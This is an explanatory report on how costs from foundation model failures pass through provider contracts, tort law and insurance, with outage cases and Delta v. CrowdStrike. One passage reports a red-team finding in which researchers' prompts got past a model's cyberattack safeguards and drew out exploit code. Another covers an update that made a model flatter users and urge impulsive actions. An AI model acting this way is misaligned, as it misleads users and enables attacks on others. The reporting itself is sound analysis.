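# Who pays when a foundation model failure cascades through downstream products

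## How one model's failure reaches many businesses

A foundation model is a large AI system, trained on very broad data, that can serve as the base for many products. Only a few companies train the leading models. Thousands of other businesses rent access to them to build products such as customer service software, coding tools and legal research services. When a model fails, the products built on it can all fail on the same day and for the same reason. Who bears the cost depends on the contracts between the companies, what courts let those harmed claim, and what insurers have agreed to cover. Courts have decided few disputes of this kind about AI. The nearest precedents concern ordinary software, especially the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world.

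In this report, the provider is the company that trains a foundation model and supplies it to others. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own product or service. The end customer is a person or firm that uses the deployer's product and has no contract with the provider. An upstream failure is a fault in the provider's model or service that harms several deployers at once.

### One product and its suppliers

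Shops buy Fin, an automated customer service agent from the software company Intercom, to answer their customers. The original Fin ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. In 2024 Intercom moved the second version to Anthropic's Claude after a "Torture Test" of the candidate models, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI later said its GPT-4.1 model powered a growing share of Intercom's AI, including key logic inside Fin. Fin now has version names of its own, such as "Apex", and Intercom advertises that it resolves 76% of queries on average. At that rate, human staff normally handle about a quarter of the queries, so their load roughly quadruples if Fin stops.

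The chain usually involves more organisations than this. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a customer service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a developer adds safety filters and company knowledge. Each can generally see and control only the part it manages. So when the chatbot gives a shopper a bad answer, the shop cannot easily tell whether the model, the filters or the company knowledge caused it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, add that once a deployer has adapted a model, nobody can cleanly separate who is responsible for which behaviour. They expect this to make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

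The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently, with separate duties for providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Wang and colleagues note that a deployer legally becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. A company that sells an AI system under its own name also counts as its provider, so Intercom would probably be a provider and the shop a deployer. The simpler terms above are enough outside discussions of EU law.

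### What goes wrong upstream

The simplest upstream failure is an outage. Late on 9 June 2025 (all times are Pacific), a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. OpenAI put peak error rates at about 35% for ChatGPT users and 25% for users of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models. The outage was worst from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. on 10 June. At 1:55 a.m., Intercom's Fin AI agent slowed down and started returning errors. In a status notice, *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025), Intercom attributed this to "a third party LLM provider" (LLM stands for large language model). It did not name the provider, but the timing suggests it was OpenAI. Intercom switched to another provider and reported that the problem lasted 18 minutes.

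Outages continued in 2026. On 2 June, several OpenAI services slowed or failed for a little over two hours, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its coding agent, Codex, had wrongly rejected customers' requests. On 30 July, a fault at a provider degraded the Claude Fable 5 model in Copilot, the coding assistant of the software platform GitHub, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026).

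A bad update is harder to notice, because the service keeps answering. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to a combination of changes that had each looked good alone. One of them rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial looked fine. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. It began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about a day.

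That episode concerned ChatGPT, OpenAI's own consumer product, so it shows how such an update gets released but not what it costs a deployer. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. A deployer that receives an unannounced update may first hear of it from its own customers.

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to the model itself. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration corrupted some outputs of three models for four to nine days, and a compiler bug affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. One bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to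 the status notice that Willison (2025) quotes. Anthropic wrote that the symptoms produced a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". It is difficult for a deployer to claim its money back after this kind of failure, because it would have to show which of its bad answers came from the bug, and most Sonnet 4 requests were unaffected by the routing error even in the worst hour.

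A security flaw is a weakness that lets someone make the model do what the provider meant to prevent. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past them. With these prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that every weaker model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, though Anthropic is an interested party. Its new filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and passes them to an older model. The repair therefore changes how coding products built on Fable 5 behave.

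The same flaw led to the sudden withdrawal of two models. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The shutdown reached GitHub Copilot, which had added Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June, though Anthropic's other models stayed available there (GitHub, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as the US commerce secretary confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return later to the cloud companies that resell it.

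Deployers had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5, so their losses were probably modest. The same order against a model they had relied on for a year would cause larger losses. It would also raise an unusual legal question, because those losses would result from the provider obeying the law rather than from a malfunction.

Finally, a model can make a systematic error, giving the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, without triggering an error message or an outage report. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This result comes from an exam, not from legal practice, but a legal research tool built on any of those models could have given its users the same bad advice, and so could a competitor's tool.

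### Why a second model is only a partial backup

The difference between eighteen minutes of trouble and six hours is a good reason to keep a spare provider. Fin describes two layers of protection. The first keeps the same model but changes the host. Anthropic's models are also available from Amazon's and Google's clouds, and OpenAI's from Microsoft's. This helps when one host goes down, but not when the model itself is faulty or becomes unavailable on every host at once, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. In those cases a deployer needs the second layer, which switches to a different model.

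Many deployers switch between models through gateways, services that route each request to whichever provider is working. *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that existing gateways treat every request as independent. If a provider fails mid-conversation, the replacement model receives the latest message without the earlier dialogue, so its reply to the end customer may not make sense.

The more serious problem is that the second model may make the same mistake as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. On Helm, the average across pairs of models was 60%, compared with 33% for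 random guessing among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

It is easy to read too much into the 60%. It does not mean that a backup repeats 60% of the first model's errors, because it leaves out all the cases in which the backup is right. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two quantities:

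shared error = J × E

Among questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong, J is the fraction that both get wrong. E is the fraction of those joint failures in which the two wrong answers match. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure is a value of E. As an illustration, suppose the main model errs on 10 questions in 100 and the backup gets 5 of those 10 right. If E is 60%, the two models give the same wrong answer on 3 of the other 5. A deployer that compares their answers would therefore see a disagreement on only 7 of the main model's 10 errors.

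Disagreement between models also doesn't show which one is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models had the correct answer for 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among the 15 was correct for only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

Choosing a backup model from a different company helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agree more in their errors, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy also mattered, and on Helm it mattered more than the company did. There, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared its wrong answers about 5 points more often. Deployers buy accurate models, and these tend to make the same mistakes. A different company name also doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the software firm Writer gave the same answer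 on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this may be an artefact, because the models may have seen the outcomes of some questions in training. The suggested causes are overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture. A deployer cannot change any of these by signing with a second provider.

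For computer code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways than weak ones, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. This may be because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. The paper's measure of overlap is 0 when models' failures overlap only as much as independence would predict. The most similar pair of weak models scored 2.40, and the least similar pair overall scored 0.80, still well above independence. Careful selection helps a little. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models and found that groups of five chosen for differences in how they produce text gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

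Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect job applicants. They had language models rank real résumés for imaginary firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, the share of applicants with no interviews would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. When each firm picked a language model at random from the set, the share was around 20%, even though the firms had not all chosen the same supplier.

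### What is lost, and how a loss moves

The law classifies losses by what was harmed, so the same fault can cause different categories of loss depending on the deployer. For example, an update might make a model confuse units of measurement. In a medication app, that error could injure a patient. In a factory's maintenance tool, it could burn out a motor, and in a shop's chatbot, it might only produce a wrong price that the shop has to honour.

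The law gives the strongest protection to people who are injured. Wang and colleagues explain that in product liability, everyone in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the court leaves them to sort out among themselves who pays. Courts generally treat property damage similarly, at least when the damaged property is not the defective product itself. Data leaks are harder to classify. If Fin showed one shopper another's address, privacy statutes might require the shop to notify people and might expose it to fines, but US courts disagree about whether someone whose data leaked has suffered a loss if no one has defrauded them.

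Pure economic loss is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property, such as missed sales during an outage, overtime for support staff or refunds to customers. Tort law gives the least protection against this kind of loss. Under the economic loss rule, US courts generally refuse tort claims for purely financial loss that a contract governs. Most of the damage from the outages, the serving bugs and the June withdrawal would be pure economic loss. Each deployer's share may be small, but an insurer that covers hundreds of deployers faces all their claims at once, which insurers call accumulation.

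A loss stays where it first falls unless contract, tort or insurance moves it.

A contract can shift a loss by requiring one party to compensate another, or leave the loss with whoever suffered it by excluding compensation. Contracts generally bind only the parties who made them, so Intercom can enforce its agreement with its model provider, but a shop that uses Fin usually cannot.

Tort law covers civil wrongs, such as negligence or the sale of a defective product, for which a victim can claim damages without a contract with the wrongdoer. It is therefore the main way for an end customer to sue a provider directly.

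In an insurance contract, an insurer agrees to pay for specified losses in return for a premium. The contract may cover the policyholder's own lost income or the damages the policyholder owes others. After paying, the insurer can often sue whoever caused the loss.

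## What the provider's contract covers and refuses

A deployer that loses money through an upstream failure will look first at its contract with the provider. Smaller deployers usually click to accept the provider's standard terms, which leave them with nearly all of the loss. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limit what a customer can recover to about a year's fees, exclude lost profits, and promise little or nothing about the quality of a model's answers. They offer more protection against copyright claims.

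Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern its API, including use of the API inside products that a deployer sells. OpenAI's equivalent was its Services Agreement of May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that a new version took effect on 1 January 2026 and quotes the same exceptions to the liability cap from it. Google has a general agreement for all its cloud services and a second document with extra rules for AI. The December 2025 version of the second document (Google Cloud, 2025) also shows how a reseller treats other companies' models.

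### What the provider promises about quality

A warranty is a promise about the thing sold, and a buyer can claim damages if the seller breaks it. Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its corporate rules. It supplies the service and its outputs "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". A deployer on these terms would struggle to identify a broken warranty after a failure like the serving bugs of 2025.

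OpenAI's May 2025 agreement went further, warranting that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which roughly means the technical manuals. If the manual gave a maximum document length and the model rejected shorter documents, the deployer had a claim. A wrong answer gave the deployer no such claim, because OpenAI declined to promise accuracy and made the deployer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". The flattering GPT-4o update probably wouldn't have broken the warranty either, unless the documentation described the model's manner in some detail.

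Google disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the October 2026 general terms. Google also warns in its AI terms that a model "may provide inaccurate or offensive Generated Output" and may give several customers the same output. OpenAI had a similar clause about repeated outputs. Both companies probably included the repeated-output clauses to prevent disputes over who owns a text, but the clauses also describe how one wrong answer reaches many deployers.

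Anthropic's terms also require the deployer to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A deployer that advertises its legal research tool as dependable and leaves out the warning is itself in breach.

### How much a deployer can recover

A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. Anthropic sets the cap at the fees the customer paid "in the previous 12 months", and OpenAI sets it at the fees for the twelve months before the event that gave rise to the claim. Google's general terms have the same twelve-month cap, according to SaaSGuard (2026), an automated contract review. For free services the limit is $5,000, according to ConductAtlas.

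Fees are a poor guide to losses. A deployer that uses a model to write product descriptions has the same cap as one that uses it to check drug doses if each pays $100,000 a year. A deployer that signed up last month has a cap of one month's fees, however large the product it has just launched.

The exclusion of consequential loss often matters more than the cap. Consequential loss follows indirectly from a breach, and lost profit is the usual example. Anthropic's terms also exclude lost revenue, goodwill and data, and "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services". The last exclusion affects deployers that keep a spare provider. When Fin switched providers during the June 2025 outage, each answer may have cost Intercom more. Under terms like Anthropic's, Intercom could not have claimed the difference.

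As an illustration, take a deployer that has paid Anthropic $240,000 over the past year. A faulty update costs it $75,000:

- $50,000 in lost profit
- $15,000 for a replacement model
- $8,000 in staff time for repairs
- $2,000 in fees for useless answers

The whole loss is far below the cap, but the exclusion removes the first two items, so the deployer could recover at most $10,000, and only if Anthropic was legally negligent or broke one of the few promises it has made.

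OpenAI's agreement has more exceptions. Neither the exclusion of consequential loss nor the cap of one year's fees applies in cases of deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, which is carelessness so serious that many courts refuse to let a contract excuse it. If OpenAI breaks its security or confidentiality commitments, only the cap applies. A deployer could therefore claim lost profits after a data leak, but no more than a year's fees in total.

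Anthropic's limits on liability make no exception for gross negligence, but they apply "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", and courts sometimes disregard a cap when there has been gross negligence. The applicable law is Irish for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Californian for everyone else.

### Outages, updates and withdrawals

Cloud companies often compensate for outages with service credits, which reduce a customer's bill when uptime falls below a promised level. Anthropic's standard terms contain neither an uptime promise nor credits for outages. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) use "service credit" to mean credit that a customer can spend on OpenAI's services, such as a prepaid balance, rather than compensation for outages. Google has service level agreements for some products, but not for those it labels as previews.

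Even where credits exist, they are small. A 10% credit on a monthly bill of $20,000 is $2,000, whether the outage cost the deployer nothing or $500,000. Uptime usually measures only whether the service replies, so bugs that corrupt answers may not qualify for a credit.

Updates are harder to cover by contract because the same update can make a model worse for one deployer and better for another. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". A customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and had to give thirty days' notice. OpenAI had expected the change in GPT-4o to be subtle, so an update like that might never have triggered a notice.

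Leaving could also be expensive. If a customer had committed to a minimum spend, the unpaid part became due immediately when the contract ended, unless the customer ended it "for cause". Read literally, the contract did not treat leaving after a bad update as termination for cause, so a deployer that left for that reason might still have had to pay the rest of its minimum spend.

Anthropic's terms have no clause on updating or retiring individual models, but Anthropic can end the whole contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. OpenAI's agreement instead listed grounds on which OpenAI could end it early, such as a breach the customer had failed to fix or a likely infringement claim against the service.

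Google gives the longest warning. ConductAtlas reports that Google promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or an important function. Google Cloud already had such a promise in 2020. It is less clear that one version of a model counts as either.

Customers have far less protection when they use preview products. Google can change or withdraw previews "at any time without prior notice", gives no indemnity for them, and limits its liability to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* listed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the label covers more than experiments. A deployer that builds on a new Google model may therefore have the least contractual protection when it knows least about how the model behaves.

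If a government order took an Anthropic model offline, as one did to Fable 5 in June 2026, deployers would probably bear their own losses, even if they had relied on the model for years. Anthropic's current terms let it suspend access when the law prohibits the service, and it "will have no liability for any damage" that results, unless a court refuses to apply the clause. The same applies when Anthropic believes there is a risk to its services, when one of its suppliers cuts it off, or when supplying the customer would become materially more expensive. A separate clause excuses either party for failures caused by "circumstances beyond its reasonable control".

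OpenAI could also suspend access when the law required it or in a security emergency. It agreed to make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow.

### Resellers and open-weight models

Many deployers buy a model from a cloud company instead of from its developer. When Google hosts a model that has its own licence or terms, Google calls the model a "Separate Offering" and "disclaims all liability" arising from the customer's use of it. Google's indemnities do not cover these models either. The list of indemnified services that Google Cloud (2026) published in April names only Google's own models, such as Gemini, Imagen and Veo.

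Under terms from Anthropic (2024), a deployer that used Claude through Google's cloud had a contract with Anthropic as well as one with Google. This makes it harder to establish who caused a failure. If answers get worse, Google can blame the model and Anthropic can blame the hosting, and the deployer may lack the technical records to show which is right.

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Under common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, the developer gives no warranty and excludes liability for damages. The deployer usually pays the developer nothing, so a liability cap based on fees would be zero anyway. In return, the deployer gets control, because the developer cannot alter or switch off a copy running on the deployer's own machines. This removes the risk of a provider outage or an unannounced update, but not the risk of a systematic error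 already in the model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google Cloud, own models | Google Cloud as reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of quality | None: "as is" | Service matches its documentation | None | None from Google |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees; $25,000 at most for previews | Google "disclaims all liability" |
| Claim for lost profits | No | Only after gross negligence, deliberate wrongdoing, or a security or confidentiality breach | No | None against Google |
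| Outage credits | None | "Service credits" are spending credit | Some products, but no previews | Depends on the product |
| Change or retirement | No clause on models; 30 days' notice to end the contract | Notice and a right to leave after a material loss of function | 12 months' notice to end a service; none for previews | Depends on the model's own terms |
| Suspension and outside events | No liability | May suspend when "required to do so by law" | May suspend over a policy breach left unfixed for 24 hours | Depends on the model's own terms |
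| Cover for copyright claims | Yes, uncapped | Yes, uncapped | Yes, but not for previews | None from Google |
| Cover for wrong answers | No | No | No | No |

### When someone outside the contract sues

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs if a named kind of claim arises. Providers began offering indemnities for copyright claims in 2023. By the end of that year, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The indemnities generally did not cover users of free versions.

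Suppose a publisher sues a deployer because its research tool reproduced an article. The deployer promptly informs the provider, which takes over the defence, chooses the lawyers and pays any judgment. Anthropic and Google cover claims about their training data as well as claims about outputs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity to outputs that API customers use or distribute. Anthropic's and OpenAI's liability caps do not apply to these payments.

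These conditions matter to deployers because their products nearly always combine a model with something else. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from such a combination. The indemnity should still apply if the model reproduced an article unaided, but not if the text came from the deployer's own database. OpenAI's condition is stricter, withdrawing the indemnity for outputs that a customer has "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products from elsewhere. Taken literally, that would exclude much of what deployers build.

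OpenAI and Google also won't cover a customer who disabled or ignored the provider's filters or citation tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refuse most trademark claims, and any claim where the customer should have known its use was infringing. Anthropic also excludes the use of a patented invention contained in an output, which could affect a coding tool that writes a patented method into a customer's software.

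None of the three covers wrong outputs under its standard terms. If a model confuses units and a medication app gives a patient the wrong dose, the copyright indemnity doesn't cover the patient's claim because the claim isn't about intellectual property.

Providers have a plausible commercial reason to cover claims over their training practices but not damage from wrong answers. A provider must defend its training practices in court anyway, and it can use the same arguments to defend all its customers. Damage from a wrong answer depends on what a deployer built and whether anyone checked the result, which the provider cannot see. This reasoning is weaker for upstream failures, where the provider's own fault affects hundreds of deployers at once, but the contracts make no exception for them.

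Customers give indemnities too, and some are broader than the ones they receive. Anthropic's customers must cover claims about the data they or their users enter, and about uses that break Anthropic's rules. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers had to cover any third-party claim related to their "Customer Applications". If the patient sued OpenAI, OpenAI could have asked the maker of the medication app to pay OpenAI's defence costs and any damages, without a cap. The clause had no exception for errors that began in the model, but courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

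Google's customers likewise cover claims about their data and applications. Google Cloud classifies a model's output as the customer's data, so customers could also have to cover a claim about the model's own answer. ConductAtlas reports that Google extended the indemnity in October 2026 to breaches involving AI agents. OpenAI makes users of its agent features responsible for the agents' actions, including purchases.

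An uncapped promise can also become expensive for the provider. If many publishers won cases against Anthropic's customers, Anthropic would owe those judgments as well as any against itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, proposes to sell shares to the public, and the new shareholders would bear part of that risk.

### Contracts that do not match

A shopper's complaint about a chatbot can involve three contracts: the shopper's with the shop, the shop's with the deployer, and the deployer's with the provider. These contracts need not have the same limits.

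Suppose a deployer supplies a chatbot to 500 shops. Each shop pays it $6,000 a year, and its liability to each is capped at that amount. The deployer pays its model provider $200,000 a year, which is also the most it can recover from the provider. A faulty update then makes the chatbot promise discounts that the shops have to honour, at a cost of $4,000 per shop. If the deployer is liable for these losses, the shops can claim the full $2 million, because each claim is below the $6,000 cap. The deployer would bear at least $1.8 million of the loss, or 90%.

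In general:

deployer's loss = number of customers × what each can claim − what the provider repays

Customers' potential claims grow with the deployer's sales, but the provider's repayment depends on how much the deployer spends on models. The gap tends to be larger for more profitable deployers, and cheaper models widen it further. If the provider halved its prices and the deployer's usage stayed the same, the cap on repayment would fall to $100,000 within a year and the deployer would bear at least 95% of the loss.

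A deployer can avoid this by giving its own customers equally weak terms. The software company IPsoft does not guarantee that its AI features give accurate answers, and it excludes outputs from its intellectual property cover. Terms like these shift the loss to the shop, which may be unable to pass it on because consumer law often prevents a business from disclaiming a price or promise it has given a shopper.

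Copyright cover can also stop at the provider's direct customer. Anthropic's indemnity protects the customer and "its personnel, successors, and assigns", but not the customer's own customers. A shop sued over copied text would therefore have to turn to the deployer. If the deployer had promised to protect the shop, Anthropic might dispute the bill, arguing that its indemnity covers infringement claims and not debts under another contract.

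Some deployers bind their customers directly to the provider's terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* gives one such clause, found in three software contracts. It does little for the end customer, because Anthropic's liability cap depends on the fees a customer has paid for its services, and an end customer usually pays Anthropic nothing.

The contracts can also split one dispute between a court and an arbitrator. Anthropic and OpenAI require arbitration, a private hearing before an arbitrator instead of a judge. A shop may be free to sue the deployer in court, so a judge could find that the model caused the loss and an arbitrator could later disagree. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. If a fault affected hundreds of deployers, each would have to bring its own case, and few would pay lawyers more than the $10,000 or so they might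 recover. The privacy of arbitration may be one reason so few disputes between deployers and providers have produced public decisions.

### What large customers negotiate

Large buyers of software commonly ask for different terms, such as a higher liability cap for data breaches, an uptime guarantee and longer notice of changes. A buyer of AI might also ask to stay on a fixed version of a model until it has tested the next one.

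There is little public evidence of how much AI providers concede. ServiceNow, a large maker of business software, signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026. The companies did not disclose the terms, though the deal reportedly includes a revenue commitment from ServiceNow, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). Such a commitment gives a deployer bargaining power, and heavier spending automatically raises a liability cap based on fees. But the commitment also makes leaving after a failure more expensive.

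Small deployers rarely have this choice. They can more easily protect themselves by tightening their contracts with their own customers, the shops, which then bear more of the loss.

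## When a business sues its supplier for its own losses

A liability cap protects a provider only if courts enforce it. The biggest current test is Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike, a dispute about ordinary software. Delta wants about $500 million, but CrowdStrike says their contract limits the claim to less than $10 million.

### The faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches business computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a software fault can crash the whole machine. At 12:09 a.m. Eastern time on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon. The file relied on 21 data fields, but the installed program was built for 20. Falcon therefore tried to read memory outside its permitted range, and Windows crashed.

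CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many kept crashing because they loaded the same file each time they restarted. Staff had to repair these machines by hand, one at a time.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting some 1.3 million customers. Its chief executive put the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The total included lost revenue, hotels and compensation for stranded passengers. Almost all of it was pure economic loss, since the outage injured nobody and the computers worked again once staff removed the faulty file.

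### What the contract allows Delta to claim

Delta and CrowdStrike signed their main agreement in June 2022. According to an online encyclopedia article on the case, *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, the two most important clauses cap each party's liability at twice the fees for the relevant subscription term and exclude consequential loss, including lost revenue, profits and goodwill. Neither clause applies if CrowdStrike acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

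In August 2024 a CrowdStrike lawyer put the company's maximum liability at less than $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). If that is right, Delta paid less than $5 million for the term and would recover less than 2% of its loss. It might recover even less, because the second clause excludes lost revenue. If Delta proves gross negligence, neither limit applies.

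Suppliers have a good reason to insist on caps. TechTarget, a technology news site, gives the example of a $100,000 contract that exposes the supplier to $20 million in claims. Few suppliers would accept that risk at that price. The cap in Delta's contract is more generous than the one year's fees in the standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it still covers almost none of Delta's loss.

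### The economic loss rule

Delta also sued in tort, hoping to recover more than the contract allows. CrowdStrike replied that Georgia's economic loss rule "specifically precludes" this, according to NBC Philadelphia. The rule generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses under a contract.

The main rationale is that companies can decide in advance who bears a risk and set the price accordingly. Suppose a supplier offers a low liability cap for $1 million a year and a high one for $1.5 million. A customer that chose the cheaper deal and then recovered all its losses in tort would get the protection of the high cap without paying the extra $500,000 a year.

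A second rationale is that financial losses spread far beyond the parties to a contract. A cancelled flight can leave a hotel without a guest and a conference without a speaker. If everyone who lost money this way could sue for carelessness, a supplier could not estimate its liability or easily insure against it. This rationale has little force against Delta, which was CrowdStrike's customer and had a contract that set out its rights.

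The rule has an exception for duties that exist independently of the contract. A repair firm that steals from a customer's office can't use the repair agreement as a defense, because theft is unlawful whatever the agreement says.

Delta argued more broadly that the rule shouldn't apply, but Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court disagreed. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes her order. She wrote that Delta's interpretation "would eviscerate" the rule and described the companies as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid it. That reasoning is less convincing for a small deployer that clicked to accept a provider's terms, but courts generally apply the rule to small businesses too.

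### What the Georgia court decided

Ellerbe issued the order on 16 May 2025, in response to CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the plaintiff still has to prove any claim that survives. Georgia's standard is especially lenient, allowing dismissal only if the court is certain that the plaintiff could not win.

The complaint that Delta Air Lines (2024) filed contains nine counts, the last two of which ask for legal fees and punitive damages.

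| Claim | What Delta alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer trespass | CrowdStrike altered Delta's systems without permission, breaking a Georgia statute | Survived |
| Trespass to personalty | CrowdStrike interfered with Delta's property, including its computers | Survived |
| Breach of contract | CrowdStrike broke promises about careful work and unauthorised access | Survived |
| Fraud | CrowdStrike misled Delta about its testing, certification and access | Mostly dismissed; a narrower claim survived |
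| Strict product liability | Falcon and the update were defective | Delta had withdrawn it |
| Gross negligence | CrowdStrike failed to take even slight care | Survived |
| Deceptive business practices | CrowdStrike advertised Falcon misleadingly | Delta had withdrawn it |

The computer trespass claim fits the exception for independent duties, because the statute forbids unauthorised access regardless of any contract. Delta had switched off automatic updates, yet the faulty file still reached its computers. Ellerbe held that Delta had "sufficiently alleged" that CrowdStrike knowingly gained unauthorised access. CrowdStrike can reply that the contract allowed it to access Delta's systems to provide the service, so the dispute will probably depend on whether that permission covered this kind of file. The claim is valuable to Delta because, according to its complaint, the statute allows recovery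 of lost profits.

Ellerbe narrowed the fraud claim considerably by dismissing the part based on statements made before the agreement of 30 June 2022, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The remaining part concerns CrowdStrike's promise in the contract not to introduce an unauthorised "back door", meaning a hidden way into Delta's computers. Delta now has to show that this promise was fraudulent, which is harder than showing that CrowdStrike broke it.

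Both companies welcomed the ruling, and news reports differed on which side it favored. Reuters led with Delta's permission to sue, while Transportation Today wrote that the judge had dismantled most of the case. Transportation Today overstated Delta's defeat. It counted two claims that Delta had already withdrawn as losses in court, and it expected the contract to cap any damages in the single-digit millions, which is a prediction by CrowdStrike's lawyer. The passages quoted from the order apply the economic loss rule, which limits tort claims, and do not decide whether the cap would still apply after a finding of gross negligence.

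### Why a test on one computer matters

Delta's complaint defines gross negligence as a failure to take the slight care that even inattentive people with common sense would take. This is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence, which requires showing only that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person. Soon after the outage, lawyers interviewed for Daily Journal's *Experts question viability of Delta's claims over cyber outage* (2024) saw this standard as one of Delta's main difficulties.

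Delta responds that if CrowdStrike had tested the update on a single computer, that computer would have crashed. Testing on one machine is about the smallest precaution a software company can take. If CrowdStrike skipped that test, and the test would certainly have exposed the fault, a jury could reasonably conclude that CrowdStrike took less than slight care. Delta adds that CrowdStrike sent the file out without a staged rollout, in which a small group of customers receives an update first, and had no way to reverse the damage remotely.

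Ellerbe found these allegations sufficient under what she called the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. She also cited a remark CrowdStrike's president made while accepting a "Most Epic Fail" prize at a hacking conference, that the company had done something "horribly wrong". The remark may impress a jury, but admitting a serious mistake is different from admitting a lack of even slight care.

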